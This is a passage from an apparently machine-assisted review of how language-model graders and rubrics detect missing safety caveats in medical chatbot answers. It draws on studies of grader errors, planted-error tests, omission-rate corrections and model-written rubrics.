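Peng and colleagues read through the leading models' mistakes and found two main patterns, which correspond closely to over-crediting and under-crediting. In one, "partial satisfaction", the grader treats a fragment of the required content as the whole. For example, one criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test (a statistical result) and its finding on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

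In "requirement expansion", the grader adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described filters that stop a coding assistant from reproducing public code, because the answer had not explicitly called the filter a necessary mitigation measure. This is similar to the blood-thinner example, since the answer included the safeguard and lacked only the expected label.

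Graders also replaced a stated requirement with their own idea of good behaviour. In one case, a criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user's request was in English. A medical grader could do the same by passing a reply that sensibly suggests ringing the family doctor when the criterion requires advice to call an ambulance.

A grader can be strict on one kind of task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often turned optional conditions into requirements, but it tended to accept near matches on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding and strict on research, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tended to be lenient on both. A developer therefore can't infer how a grader will treat medical warnings from how it treats code. The errors of the three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research and 20.6%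 on coding. This is more encouraging for panels of graders than the shared mistakes that Rao and Callison-Burch reported, but those came from cases where a separate classifier was confidently wrong, and such cases probably mislead many models.

Telling a grader to be strict does not reliably make it more accurate. Peng and colleagues told six models, on a fifth of the cases, to pass a criterion only if the output covered it explicitly and completely. On research reports, balanced accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.0 points for four models and rose by at most 1.0 for the other two. On coding, the effect ranged from a loss of 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6 to a gain of 11.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. The opposite instruction, to accept equivalent wording, also helped some models and hurt others.

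Asking the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the grader is usually right about that criterion. If it detects a missing warning in 30% of runs, a majority of five runs will detect it only 16% of the time. On coding, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right for about a fifth of the criteria, and its accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine.

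The human labellers' rules deal with both errors and would suit medical graders too. Paraphrases count unless the criterion demands a particular term. An output that discusses a related topic but leaves out a required qualifier, number or step fails. A pass requires evidence in the text, so an output can't pass merely because it seems reasonable.

A coding example in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) shows that a grader can score the same content inconsistently. The task was to change one default setting, and twelve of fourteen systems made the same effective change as the reference solution. Four of those twelve changed nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Researchers could easily run a similar test in medicine by inserting one warning sentence into many replies and counting how often the grader finds it.

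### Accuracy by type of criterion

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders can tell if a reply followed an instruction, such as to give the recommended length of stay for every destination in an itinerary. Each of its 3,486 cases has an instruction, a real model's reply and one criterion. The criteria are sorted by what they require.

To produce the labels, four models first graded each reply against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the Easy set (2,034 cases). Two other models reviewed the rest, and the cases on which these two agreed became the Hard set (1,452 cases). People agreed with the labels 85.0% of the time in a check of 160 cases.

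GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the Easy set and 56.0% on the Hard set, barely better than guessing. The Hard scores are difficult to compare across models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that set the Hard labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 55.7%, was one of the four graders whose disagreements defined the set.

The table gives plain accuracy for the criterion types closest to caveats.

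| Criterion type | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must include certain content | 77.1% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Must leave certain content out | 80.4% | 87.8% | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| Must respond correctly to a condition | 78.0% | 84.8% | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| Must meet a standard of quality | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| All criteria | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

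A required caveat belongs in the first row, which covers required content. All four graders scored within about one point of their overall accuracy there. Three of the four did worse on standards of quality, which resemble HealthBench's general criteria on "appropriate" hedging. These accuracies combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how often a grader credited content that was absent.

The method of grading mattered more than the type of criterion. With written reasoning, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% accuracy when it judged each criterion in a separate call and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. Without reasoning, it reached 75.5% and 63.4%. HealthBench uses the most accurate of these four combinations, judging one criterion per call with a short explanation. Peng and colleagues likewise found that, on coding records, every model they tested lost accuracy when given four or five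 criteria in a call.

Neither test contains medical caveats. The kinds of error probably carry over, because accepting half a requirement isn't specific to code or travel scripts, but the percentages are less likely to. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous, called for subjective preference or combined several independent conditions, and HealthBench has many criteria like these. A medical grader also needs knowledge that the other tasks don't require, such as that a warning about "anticoagulants" covers warfarin. On the other hand, a reply to a health question is much shorter than a 7,100-token report, so a grader has less text in which to miss a sentence.

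### When "met" means that something is wrong

Negative criteria add a third kind of error, in which the grader reads the answer correctly but returns the opposite verdict. Suppose the criterion "fails to mention the interaction with warfarin" is worth -8 points. If the answer includes the warning, the correct verdict is "not met", which can seem like a bad mark for a good answer. A grader that treats "met" as praise will return "met" instead, and the answer will lose 8 points.

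| Answer | Correct verdict on the -8 criterion | Reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with the warning | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Everything except the warning | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The reversal nearly eliminates the score difference between the two answers, which stay in the right order only because a positive criterion rewards the warning. Without such a criterion, the order flips. For example, the neck-pain rubric described earlier deducts 5 points for omitting advice on when to seek help but gives none for including it. If the grader reverses that verdict, an answer that meets the other two criteria scores 0.67 with the advice and 1.00 without it.

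Developers evidently expect this confusion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *RubricHub* (2026) both reprint grading instructions with HealthBench's rule that a good reply should receive "false" on a negative criterion. RubricHub's version includes an example in which a user asks whether smoking is good for them and the assistant says no. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", so the right verdict is "false". *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains the point over several paragraphs and tells the grader whether each criterion is negative. It adds that a negative criterion may mention what a good response would contain, but the grader should check only for the fault.

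There seems to be no published count of how often graders make this mistake, and a warning about it in the instructions doesn't show that it is common. RubricEval can't show how common the mistake is either, because its criteria on leaving content out are phrased positively, so that a reply meets them by omitting the unwanted content.

HealthBench's mirrored pairs of criteria would allow a direct test. No answer can both mention the interaction and fail to mention it, so if a grader marks both criteria as met, at least one verdict is wrong. The grader's explanation would show whether it misread the answer or reversed the verdict. If the grader notes the warning in its explanation but still marks "fails to mention" as met, it has reversed the verdict.

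### Do language models notice absent text?

A grader that understands negative criteria still has to detect that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version of this task. The benchmark removes about a tenth of the lines in poems and code changes, and about a tenth of the numbers in sequences. Models receive both the original and shortened versions and must identify the missing parts. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, with 95.4% on number sequences and 30.9% on code changes.

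Finding added text was much easier. Three models given documents with extra lines scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Fu and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to find because attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, has nothing to act on in a gap. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Reasoning raised them by only 7.9%. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the scores are better evidence of the contrast between additions and deletions than of current ability.

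A criterion helps a model by specifying what to look for, rather than where to look, as the marker does. In the study of clinical notes described at the start, Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the improvement in detecting omissions came from giving the grader a list of concrete facts. The rest came from making it give a separate verdict on whether each fact was present. HealthBench's procedure already does both.

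Omissions were harder to detect when traces of the missing content remained. The best of the eight basic designs ranked the flawed note below the sound one in 69.0% of pairs when the fact was completely gone, 60.7% when a fragment survived, and 52.6% when a full second mention remained. Guessing would give 50%. The last result matters less for rubrics, because a second mention would usually satisfy the criterion. Fragments probably lead graders to over-credit medical answers in a similar way. For example, an answer that lists "blood thinners" among the medicines to tell a pharmacist about, without mentioning bleeding, contains a fragment of the warning.

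Omissions may be no harder for people to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed messages to patients, drafted by AI and containing planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The study used a different task and different texts, so it doesn't show that physicians would outperform a model at grading against a rubric.

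### Two verdicts or four

A vague warning forces a binary grader to choose between over-crediting and giving nothing. GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta that Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) present in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, gives its grader four verdicts instead. It has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it, with about 15 checks per question. An answer can meet a check (1 point), partially meet it (0.5), miss it (0) or contradict it (-2). Each check belongs to one of three tiers of importance, and within a tier the score is:

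(meets + 0.5 × partially meets - 2 × contradicts) ÷ (meets + partially meets + missing + 2 × contradicts)

A contradiction therefore loses the answer points and also counts as two checks in the denominator. In the overall score, the checks that a correct answer must meet carry 60% of the weight, valuable additions 30% and background 10%. The table treats the four parts of the ibuprofen rubric as checks in one tier and assumes that the answer gets the other three right.

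| What the answer says about warfarin | GAMUT verdict | GAMUT score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | Meets | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Check that it suits your other medicines" | Partially meets | 0.88 | 0.60 or 1.00, depending on the grader |
| Nothing | Missing | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin" | Contradicts | 0.20 | 0.60 |

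HealthBench separates the last two rows only if the physician also wrote a negative criterion for the false statement. GAMUT separates them automatically, which makes it easier to count omissions separately from errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring model, 29.2% of verdicts were "missing" and 4.1% were "contradicts". For Claude Opus 4.8, they were 38.6% and 2.6%. Omissions outnumbered contradictions for all 14 models.

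The middle verdict, which gives partial credit, works poorly for safety warnings. Chen and colleagues give the example of an answer that names a plant's genus but not its species, which deserves some credit in a quiz but may not help someone about to eat a mushroom. Giving half credit for "see a doctor if you're worried" has the same problem. A middle verdict also adds another boundary for graders to disagree about, and Peng and colleagues chose binary labels partly because graded ones need more subjective calibration.

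A benchmark can record partial verdicts without giving them points. Between 9% and 14% of GAMUT verdicts were partial, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 missed 42.0% of checks and partially met another 14.0%, so its omission rate is 42% if vague content counts as present and 56% if it doesn't. A binary benchmark would report only one figure, so readers couldn't tell how much it reflected the grader's leniency.

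More verdicts don't remove that leniency. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were the graders, their scores for each model differed by at most 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini did, but ranked the models in broadly the same order.

### Correcting an omission rate

If physicians have checked a sample of a grader's verdicts, researchers can use the grader's sensitivity and specificity in that sample to correct its reported omission rate. Sensitivity is the share of missing caveats that the grader marks as missing, so it falls when the grader credits absent caveats. Specificity is the share of caveats present in the answers that the grader marks as present, so it falls when the grader overlooks them.

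The grader's reported rate combines the omissions it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 - specificity) × (1 - true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity - 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders.

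Suppose a grader detects missing warfarin warnings with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and reports that 28% of replies lack the warning. The true rate is (0.28 + 0.90 - 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 - 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.60 = 30%. Out of 1,000 replies, 300 lack the warning. The grader flags 210 of these, plus 70 of the 700 that contain it, for a total of 280. The reported rate is close to the true rate only because the 90 replies wrongly credited with the warning nearly offset the 70 wrongly marked as lacking it. A quarter of the flagged replies contain the warning, and the formula can't be used to identify them.

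When the two errors don't cancel, the correction can be large. An observed rate of 10% from this grader would mean no warnings were missing, and an observed rate of 50% would mean 67% were. The grader's errors also make models look more alike than they are. Two models with observed rates of 20% and 40% have true rates of about 17% and 50%.

The result depends heavily on the two estimates. With 50 missing and 50 present caveats in the physicians' sample, each could easily be off by several points:

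| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate when the grader reports 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 26% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 24% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 35% |

The formula also requires the grader to do better than guessing, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. This means that sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the sum is only slightly higher. In the example the sum is 1.60, so an error of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 1.7 points. One grader that Fox and colleagues told to check clinical notes for completeness as well as accuracy flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission and 31.8% of the sound ones. Its sum is 1.085, so the same error would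 move the corrected rate by almost 12 points.

The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the physicians' sample as in the replies to be corrected, which is harder to satisfy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. In a labelled sample, GPT-5.4 had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The correction assumes that these rates hold across all 65,704 pairs.

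The assumption can easily fail for caveats when researchers move from one model to another. Suppose a new model also omits the warfarin warning in 30% of replies, but usually writes "check with your doctor" instead. The grader accepts many of these sentences as the warning, so its sensitivity drops to 0.50 and it reports an omission rate of 22%. A correction that still uses a sensitivity of 0.70 gives 20%, so the new model seems safer than the old one because its warnings are vaguer.

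Fresh physician labels for each model avoid this problem. They also allow a simpler correction, a version of one in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Researchers take the omission rate physicians found in the sample, then add the grader's rate on the full set minus its rate on the sample. If the physicians' rate is 32%, and the grader's rates are 30% on the sample and 28% on the full set, the simplest estimate is 32 + (28 - 30) = 30%.

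All three rates must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns agents that handle transactions, reports a mismatch of this kind: its sensitivity of about 0.2 counts patterns of error, but the formula needs a figure for single conversation turns. Similarly, in medicine, a sensitivity measured on whole replies with at least one missing caveat can't correct a rate that counts criteria. According to the same paper, if a grader flags nothing, no correction is possible without independent human labels. A count of zero missing caveats could mean that the model omitted none or that the grader missed every omission.

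Finally, the formula treats the physicians' labels as correct. If two physicians disagree about whether "check that it suits your other medicines" is a sufficient warning, their labels give different sensitivities and specificities, and therefore different corrected rates.

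## Which omissions does the rubric never check?

Statistical corrections apply only to criteria in the rubric. Suppose the chatbot's next answer to the man with the sore knee warns him about warfarin and gives the usual dose, the daily limit and the advice on food. It meets all four criteria of the rubric used earlier and scores 1.00. But it doesn't tell him that some cold remedies also contain ibuprofen, so he may unknowingly take a double dose. No criterion mentions cold remedies, so even a grader that made no mistakes would give the answer full marks.

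One way to find gaps in a rubric is to damage a good answer on purpose and see whether its score falls. Rereading the rubric won't reliably reveal them, because it's hard to notice a criterion that isn't there. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test thousands of times on three medical benchmarks.

### Planting one error in an answer

The researchers took 500 conversations from HealthBench, the 525 tasks of HealthBench Professional and 585 cases from LiveMedBench, and had o3 answer them. Drawing on published research and the advice of clinicians, they defined 13 types of error. Three of these correspond to the missing warning, question and hedge:

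- omission, where the answer leaves out a critical step, instruction or safeguard;
- failure to seek information, where it doesn't ask for facts or tests that it needs;
- overconfidence, where it expresses more certainty than the evidence allows.

Most of the other ten add something wrong to the answer, such as a false dose, an invented study or advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care (under-triage). "Missed contraindication" is also one of these. In one example, the edit replaced the paracetamol or ibuprofen suggested for a child with aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children.

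The researchers went ahead with an edit only if two models agreed that the answer offered an opportunity for the given error. A third model then made the edit and left the rest of the answer alone. For an omission, it could only remove text and tidy the wording around the gap. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the answer still read smoothly. The instructions for this check include an example of an edit that fails because it deletes the advice on what to do with a diabetes drug during a vomiting illness but leaves a closing line that refers to that advice.

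This produced 6,344 pairs, each with an original answer and a copy containing one planted error. The grader scored both answers separately on the benchmark's rubric.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) assessed whether the errors mattered in 117 of the HealthBench pairs, nine for each type of error. Two reviewers judged each pair, and in 80.3% of the 234 reviews they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs.

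Omissions were among the errors the reviewers took most seriously, with a "yes" in 17 of 18 reviews, compared with 12 of 18 for overconfidence and 10 of 18 for failure to seek information. Reviewers agreed on only three of the nine overconfidence pairs, perhaps because a missing hedge changes how firmly a patient believes something rather than what the answer tells the patient to do. These figures are rough because there were only nine pairs per error type.

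### Paired AUROC and ties

Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with the paired AUROC, which measures how reliably a score separates the better answer in a pair from the worse one:

paired AUROC = share of pairs where the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A rubric that always gives the original the higher score gets 1, and one that picks a winner at random gets 0.5.

A tie nearly always means that no criterion's verdict changed. If the ibuprofen answer had included a sentence about cold remedies and the edit removed it, both versions would score 1.00 on the four-part rubric. A rubric that ties on every pair has a paired AUROC of 0.5, as does one that produces random differences, so the share of ties is needed to tell them apart.

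| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench Professional had the most ties, probably in part because its rubrics average 2.16 criteria, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample.

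On HealthBench, the original won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types: under-triage (72.8%), treatment errors (60.5%) and missed contraindications (56.7%). It won only 19.9% of the pairs with wrong doses and 15.8% of those with wrong thresholds, although reviewers had unanimously said that both errors could change a patient's care.

When the altered answer scores higher, inconsistent grading is the most likely reason. Regrading the same HealthBench answers on another day changed the result (win, tie or loss) for 13.1% of pairs. Inconsistent grading should also give the original some undeserved wins, so wins minus losses is a better measure than wins alone of how many errors were detected with the rubric.

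### Omissions, missing questions and lost hedges

The table shows the results for the three types closest to caveats. It leaves out the HealthBench and HealthBench Professional results for failure to seek information, which are based on only 6 and 14 pairs.

| Planted error | Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
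| Omission | HealthBench | 226 | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 0.615 (0.573–0.655) |
| Omission | LiveMedBench | 237 | 16.9% | 76.4% | 6.7% | 0.551 (0.521–0.582) |
| Omission | HealthBench Professional | 157 | 9.6% | 87.9% | 2.6% | 0.535 (0.510–0.564) |
| Failure to seek information | LiveMedBench | 64 | 20.4% | 70.3% | 9.4% | 0.555 (0.492–0.625) |
| Overconfidence | HealthBench | 73 | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 0.541 (0.479–0.603) |
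| Overconfidence | LiveMedBench | 171 | 9.3% | 80.7% | 10.0% | 0.497 (0.465–0.529) |
| Overconfidence | HealthBench Professional | 48 | 2.1% | 93.7% | 4.1% | 0.490 (0.458–0.521) |

Omission is one of only three types of flaw that the rubrics detected better than chance on all three benchmarks, but detection was weak. On HealthBench, the intact answer outscored the one with the planted omission more often than the reverse, by 23 percentage points. If chance differences in score favour each answer equally often, the rubrics detected fewer than one in four of the planted omissions. They did not detect overconfidence reliably better than chance on any benchmark.

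Changing the grader didn't help with omissions. On 2,039 HealthBench pairs with edits by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a paired AUROC of 0.656 over all error types, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1. It did much better on under-triage (0.851 against 0.686) and unsupported extra diagnoses (0.780 against 0.512). But on omissions, Gemini scored 0.600, GLM 5.2 scored 0.596 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.627, which are too close to rank. A grader with more medical knowledge may recognise a bad recommendation even when the criterion is loosely worded, but nothing in the altered answer indicates that a sentence was deleted.

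Only six edits to the 500 HealthBench answers passed the checks for failure to seek information. The editing model can delete a question only if the answer contains one, so the low count suggests that o3 seldom asked a question important enough to remove, although strict checks may also have reduced the number. Every planted omission removes something that o3 had included, so this method can't test the caveats that models habitually leave out. Rubrics may cover those caveats better or worse than the ones tested.

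### Specific and generic criteria

To explain the ties, Farrow and colleagues examined the HealthBench rubrics. They called the 34 consensus criteria "generic" and the criteria that a physician wrote for a single conversation "specific". Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each specific criterion concerned the content that the planted error had changed.

The researchers found that only 1,170 of 14,374 combinations of a specific criterion and a planted error (8.1%) were relevant in this sense. Relevant criteria had a paired AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for generic criteria and 0.51 (chance level) for specific criteria about something else. The advantage therefore comes from naming the fact that changed, so a specific criterion about the daily limit does not help detect a missing warning.

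A generic criterion such as "appropriate hedging" leaves the grader to work out what the answer should have hedged, while a specific one such as "says that trials of glucosamine disagree" supplies that knowledge. The researchers had already seen this effect in a separate experiment on 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical research questions. On the hardest pairs, a small grader, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.736 with detailed rubrics but only 0.397 with a generic one, so with the generic rubric it preferred the false answers more often than the correct ones. Removing the fact-specific criteria from the detailed rubrics lowered GPT-4.1's score on those pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

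That experiment was unusually easy for the detailed rubrics, since the model that wrote them had access to the research abstract from which the correct answer came. It also tested false statements rather than omissions. The HealthBench figures show how much coverage varies:

| Planted error | Answers with at least one relevant specific criterion | Paired AUROC of relevant criteria | Paired AUROC of generic criteria |
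|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 76% | 0.732 | 0.589 |
| Omission | 65% | 0.589 | 0.504 |
| Treatment error | 55% | 0.677 | 0.667 |
| Missed contraindication | 53% | 0.723 | 0.634 |
| Overconfidence | 21% | 0.519 | 0.511 |
| Wrong threshold | 12% | 0.638 | 0.501 |
| Invented evidence | 5% | 0.475 | 0.509 |
| All 13 types | 34% | 0.609 | 0.541 |

A physician can anticipate that a patient with chest pain needs urgent advice, and usually writes a criterion for it. It is much harder to anticipate which numbers in an answer might be wrong, or which claims might leave out a needed "may". For 79% of the overconfident answers, the rubric had no specific criterion on the overconfident claim.

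Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limitation of rubrics. This fits the results for thresholds, where the few relevant criteria worked fairly well, but it explains only part of the results for omissions. In 122 of the 189 omissions they examined, at least one specific criterion covered the deleted content. Yet the original scored higher in only 76 of all 226 omission pairs. Even if all 76 were among the 122 covered omissions, at least 46 covered omissions (38%) did not lower the score.

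Several things could explain these 46 cases. Another sentence may still satisfy the criterion, for instance when the answer tells the user twice to see a doctor and the edit removes only one instance. The original answer may have already failed the criterion because it lacked another required detail. Or the grader may have accepted a leftover fragment, as the previous section described. The published figures don't show which explanation applies to each case.

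The figure of 35% of omissions without a relevant criterion is probably too low as well. It is based on only 189 of the 226 planted omissions. The other 37 were most likely left out because the rubrics for those conversations contained only generic criteria. If so, about 46% of the planted omissions had no specific criterion covering them.

Writing more criteria is not enough. HealthBench conversations with more criteria had fewer ties, but their paired AUROC was not clearly higher. It was 0.573 for the shortest rubrics (roughly 2 to 6 criteria), 0.638 for those with about 10 to 13, and 0.597 for the longest (16 to 31), with overlapping margins of error. Each extra criterion gives the grader another chance to change its verdict by accident, so many of the pairs that no longer tied were ranked in the wrong order.

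### Can a general criterion or a fact-check fill the gap?

One possible remedy is a single criterion meant to cover every omission. Farrow and colleagues tried this with a rubric of 13 general criteria, one for each type of error and each worth -7 points. The criterion for omissions was "The model fails to include a critical management step, instruction or safeguard."

GPT-4.1 marked the omission criterion as met for only 5 of the 226 answers with a planted omission (2.2%). With the matching criterion for invented evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of cases, but it also called most of a small set of genuine studies fictional. With an earlier wording of the omission criterion, the grader marked the criterion as met even when it explained that nothing was missing, which is the reversed verdict discussed in the previous section.

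The grader also found no omission in any of the 226 original answers, but many of them must have lacked something a physician wanted, because o3's answers averaged only about 0.61 on the physicians' rubrics.

GPT-4.1 marked the general criterion on failing to seek information as met for about 45% of the 500 original answers, so the criterion couldn't distinguish altered answers from unaltered ones. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since o3 seems to have asked few questions. The criterion on overconfidence caught 15.1% of planted cases.

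The researchers also tried checking facts against the web. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, turned each claim into a search query and judged whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. The planted error appeared among the extracted claims in 88.7% of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged 87.5% of those errors unsupported. The check therefore flagged about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It also flagged 55.3% of the corresponding passages in the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those were real mistakes.

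This test did not cover omissions or failures to seek information. The procedure looks up claims taken from the answer's sentences, so deleting the warfarin warning only removes one claim to check. The dose, the daily limit and the food advice are still true, so the answer would pass even with better search results.

A search can still catch some omissions, because leaving something out sometimes makes a remaining sentence false. If the answer states that "the only people who should avoid ibuprofen are those with stomach ulcers", a search will show that this is false. A search can also start from the question instead of the answer. Looking up ibuprofen together with the man's other medicines would turn up the interaction with warfarin, which someone could add to the rubric. But someone must first list what the answer should contain, and that list can have gaps too.

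### Incomplete lists written by models

Many developers now ask language models to write rubrics, which saves physicians' time. But writing a rubric requires listing all the correct items, and models are worse at that than at judging whether an item is correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two skills in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*.

In the simplest test, a model was given 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged each word separately or listed every word that fitted. GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.932 for judging and 0.673 for listing. The largest open model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.769 and 0.483. The model did not have to recall any words in either task.

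Step-by-step reasoning almost removed GPT-5.1's deficit on this task, raising its listing score to 0.976, probably because the model could apply the rule word by word. No such rule generates the warnings an answer about ibuprofen needs. Writing software tests from a prose description of what the software should do is a closer comparison. On that task, reasoning cut the gap between judging and writing from 0.274 to 0.096 for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not help GPT-5.1.

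Chen and colleagues then planted mistakes in finished lists and asked models to review them. On the word task, after subtracting false alarms, models detected 30% of wrongly included items and 9% of missing ones, though the 9% was not clearly different from zero. A reviewer can check an item that is on the list but has to think of a missing one. Asking a second model to review a rubric may therefore remove bad criteria without adding missing ones.

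The pattern also appeared in a deployed system with 43,227 scored items, where omissions were about ten times as common as wrong inclusions in the model-written answer keys. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the count relies on a model's judgement of what belonged in each key, and such judgements were unstable in borderline cases.

None of these tests involved medical rubrics. A mistake is less likely to be noticed when a rubric lacks a warning than when an answer key lacks an acceptable answer, because the rubric lets an incomplete reply pass. The gap in the answer key causes a correct reply to be marked wrong, and whoever wrote the reply may complain.

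### Turning omissions into criteria

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to find missing criteria before a rubric is used. Their method has a language model write five draft rubrics for a question, keeps the one that best separates answers by a stronger model from answers by a weaker one, and then looks for gaps. The step aimed at omissions, "completeness probing", works like this:

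1. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric.
2. A second call to a model, which receives the question and this answer but not the rubric, lists what a good answer would still need.
3. A third call turns each relevant point that the rubric doesn't yet cover into a new criterion.

Suppose the draft rubric for the ibuprofen question covers only the dose, the daily limit and the food advice. The first model writes an answer with only those three things. The reviewer objects that the man takes warfarin, and a criterion on the interaction is added to the rubric. The answer is designed to expose gaps in the rubric by including only what the rubric requires.

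The weak point is the second step, where the reviewer has to notice an omission without a list. Graders did this poorly in the study of clinical notes described at the start, and again with Farrow's general criterion. Rubricon has some advantages over those graders. The reviewer needs to find a gap only once, because a criterion for it then stays in the rubric. Developers can also repeat the whole round, and a physician can read the proposed criteria before anyone uses them.

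A later step may delete a criterion that checks for a good caveat. The method compares how often five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one meet each criterion, and deletes the criterion if the stronger model's rate is more than 10 percentage points lower. If one of the five strong answers mentions warfarin (20%) and one of the three weak answers does too (33%), the difference is -13 points and the criterion is deleted. If neither model mentions a caveat, the difference is zero and this step keeps the criterion.

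Tkachenko and colleagues report that, across the benchmarks they used, Rubricon's scores agreed with scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's scores did. A small model trained on Rubricon's rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on the strongest alternative. Both results use expert rubrics as the standard, so they can't show whether the method finds warnings that the experts themselves forgot. Adding a criterion for such a warning could even lower the agreement.

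Researchers could test this directly by combining the two studies. They would take answers that physicians consider complete, delete one warning from each, and compare how often the score falls under the original rubric and under the expanded one.

### Cases that the benchmark barely contains

Even a flawless rubric applies only to the conversation it was written for. A benchmark with few conversations about a problem therefore gives little information about whether models include the caveats that problem calls for.

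*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis published in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 conversations about mental health among HealthBench's 5,000. Flathers and colleagues worked with 610, so the number depends on where one draws the line. The 332 are unevenly spread:

| Topic | Share of mental-health conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
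| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

A missing caveat can be especially dangerous in the three rarer topics. Someone in a suicidal crisis needs to know where to get immediate help, and a reply to someone with psychosis should avoid reinforcing a harmful belief. If a model leaves out the crisis line in all 15 conversations about suicidal crisis and loses 0.40 on each, its overall HealthBench score falls by 0.0012, which is too small to notice.

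The analysis recommends reporting results separately for each clinical area. Mental-health scores differed from overall scores by -0.034 to +0.047, depending on the system. In the example, a separate mental-health score would fall by 0.018, which is easier to see but still small. A score for suicidal crisis alone would fall by the full 0.40.

But separate reporting can't make up for missing cases. If a model omits a vital warning in 30% of its replies about psychosis, there is a 34% chance that it will include the warning in all three of HealthBench's conversations on the subject. The remedy is to write more conversations about rare and dangerous problems, even if that makes the benchmark less representative of what people usually ask. Farrow and colleagues did something similar with LiveMedBench, where only 84 of the 2,666 English cases concerned emergency referrals. They raised the share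 of such cases from 3.1% to 15.3% in their sample.

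## When is the required caveat itself wrong?

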